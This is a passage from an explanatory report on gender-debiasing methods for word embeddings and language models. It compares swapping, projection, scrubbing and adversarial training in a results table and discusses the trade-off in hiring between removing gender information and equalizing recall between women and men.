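| Swapping words and names, newswire vectors | correlation with human ratings of similarity | 0.385 | 0.380 |
| Balanced text, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning | 53.6% | 54.6% |
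| Scrubbing, résumé scores | best candidates found | 67% | 74% |
| Adversary, original biographies | best candidates found | 67% | 76% |
| Adversary, scrubbed biographies | best candidates found | 74% | 78% |

The first four rows are from Lu and colleagues and Hall Maudslay and colleagues, the fifth is from Görge and colleagues, and the last three are averages over Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's nine embeddings. Llama scored 60.0% on HellaSwag before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning lowered its score, but balancing the text did not lower it further.

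Projection can do far more damage when a model has already adapted to its vectors. In Lu and colleagues' language model, applying hard debiasing after training raised perplexity from 83 to 1,128, making the model useless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested analogies that any treatment should preserve, such as boy–girl and nephew–niece. On newswire vectors, the error rate rose from 9.3% without treatment to 27.1% with the best version of projection, but fell with swapping.

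The gains in the résumé rows depend on which scores the models are compared with. The models learned from biased scores, but the table reports their error against unbiased ones, and a model without gender information has more trouble learning the penalty for being a woman. Measured against the biased scores, which are all an employer has, scrubbing looks slightly harmful, with the average error rising from 0.057 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1.

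### Removing information or equalizing outcomes

Scrubbing and adversarial training are meant to keep gender out of the decision. An employer could instead set a requirement for the results, such as that the system find the same share of the best women as of the best men. The two aims are often compatible, as they were on the original biographies, but they can conflict.

BERT on scrubbed biographies is one such case. Without the adversary, the model found 40 of the 49 best men and 34 of the 51 best women. With it, the model found 45 men and 35 women. The adversary was a further attempt to remove gender, but it widened the recall gap from 15 to 23 points. The top 100 became marginally more even, from a 42–58 split to 43–57. An employer who wants the smallest gap would reject the adversary, but one who wants to find the most good candidates of either sex would keep it. These differences of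 one to five people could be due to chance, but employers would face the same choice if a larger sample showed the same pattern.

A sharper conflict arises when the applicant's file already contains the bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that managers typically rate women five points lower than men for the same work. A man and a woman who are equally good apply with ratings of 80 and 75. A system without information about gender will rank him first. To rank them equally, it has to add five points to her rating, which requires information about her gender. It would then also add five points for a woman whose manager had rated her fairly, and rank her above a man with an identical file.

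In the synthetic profiles, the scores the models learned from were biased but the candidates' competency ratings were not, which helps explain why scrubbing worked so well there. Real files may contain both kinds of bias. Whichever aim an employer chooses, someone has to keep a record of applicants' gender outside the scoring system to calculate a recall gap or compare how many women and men pass.
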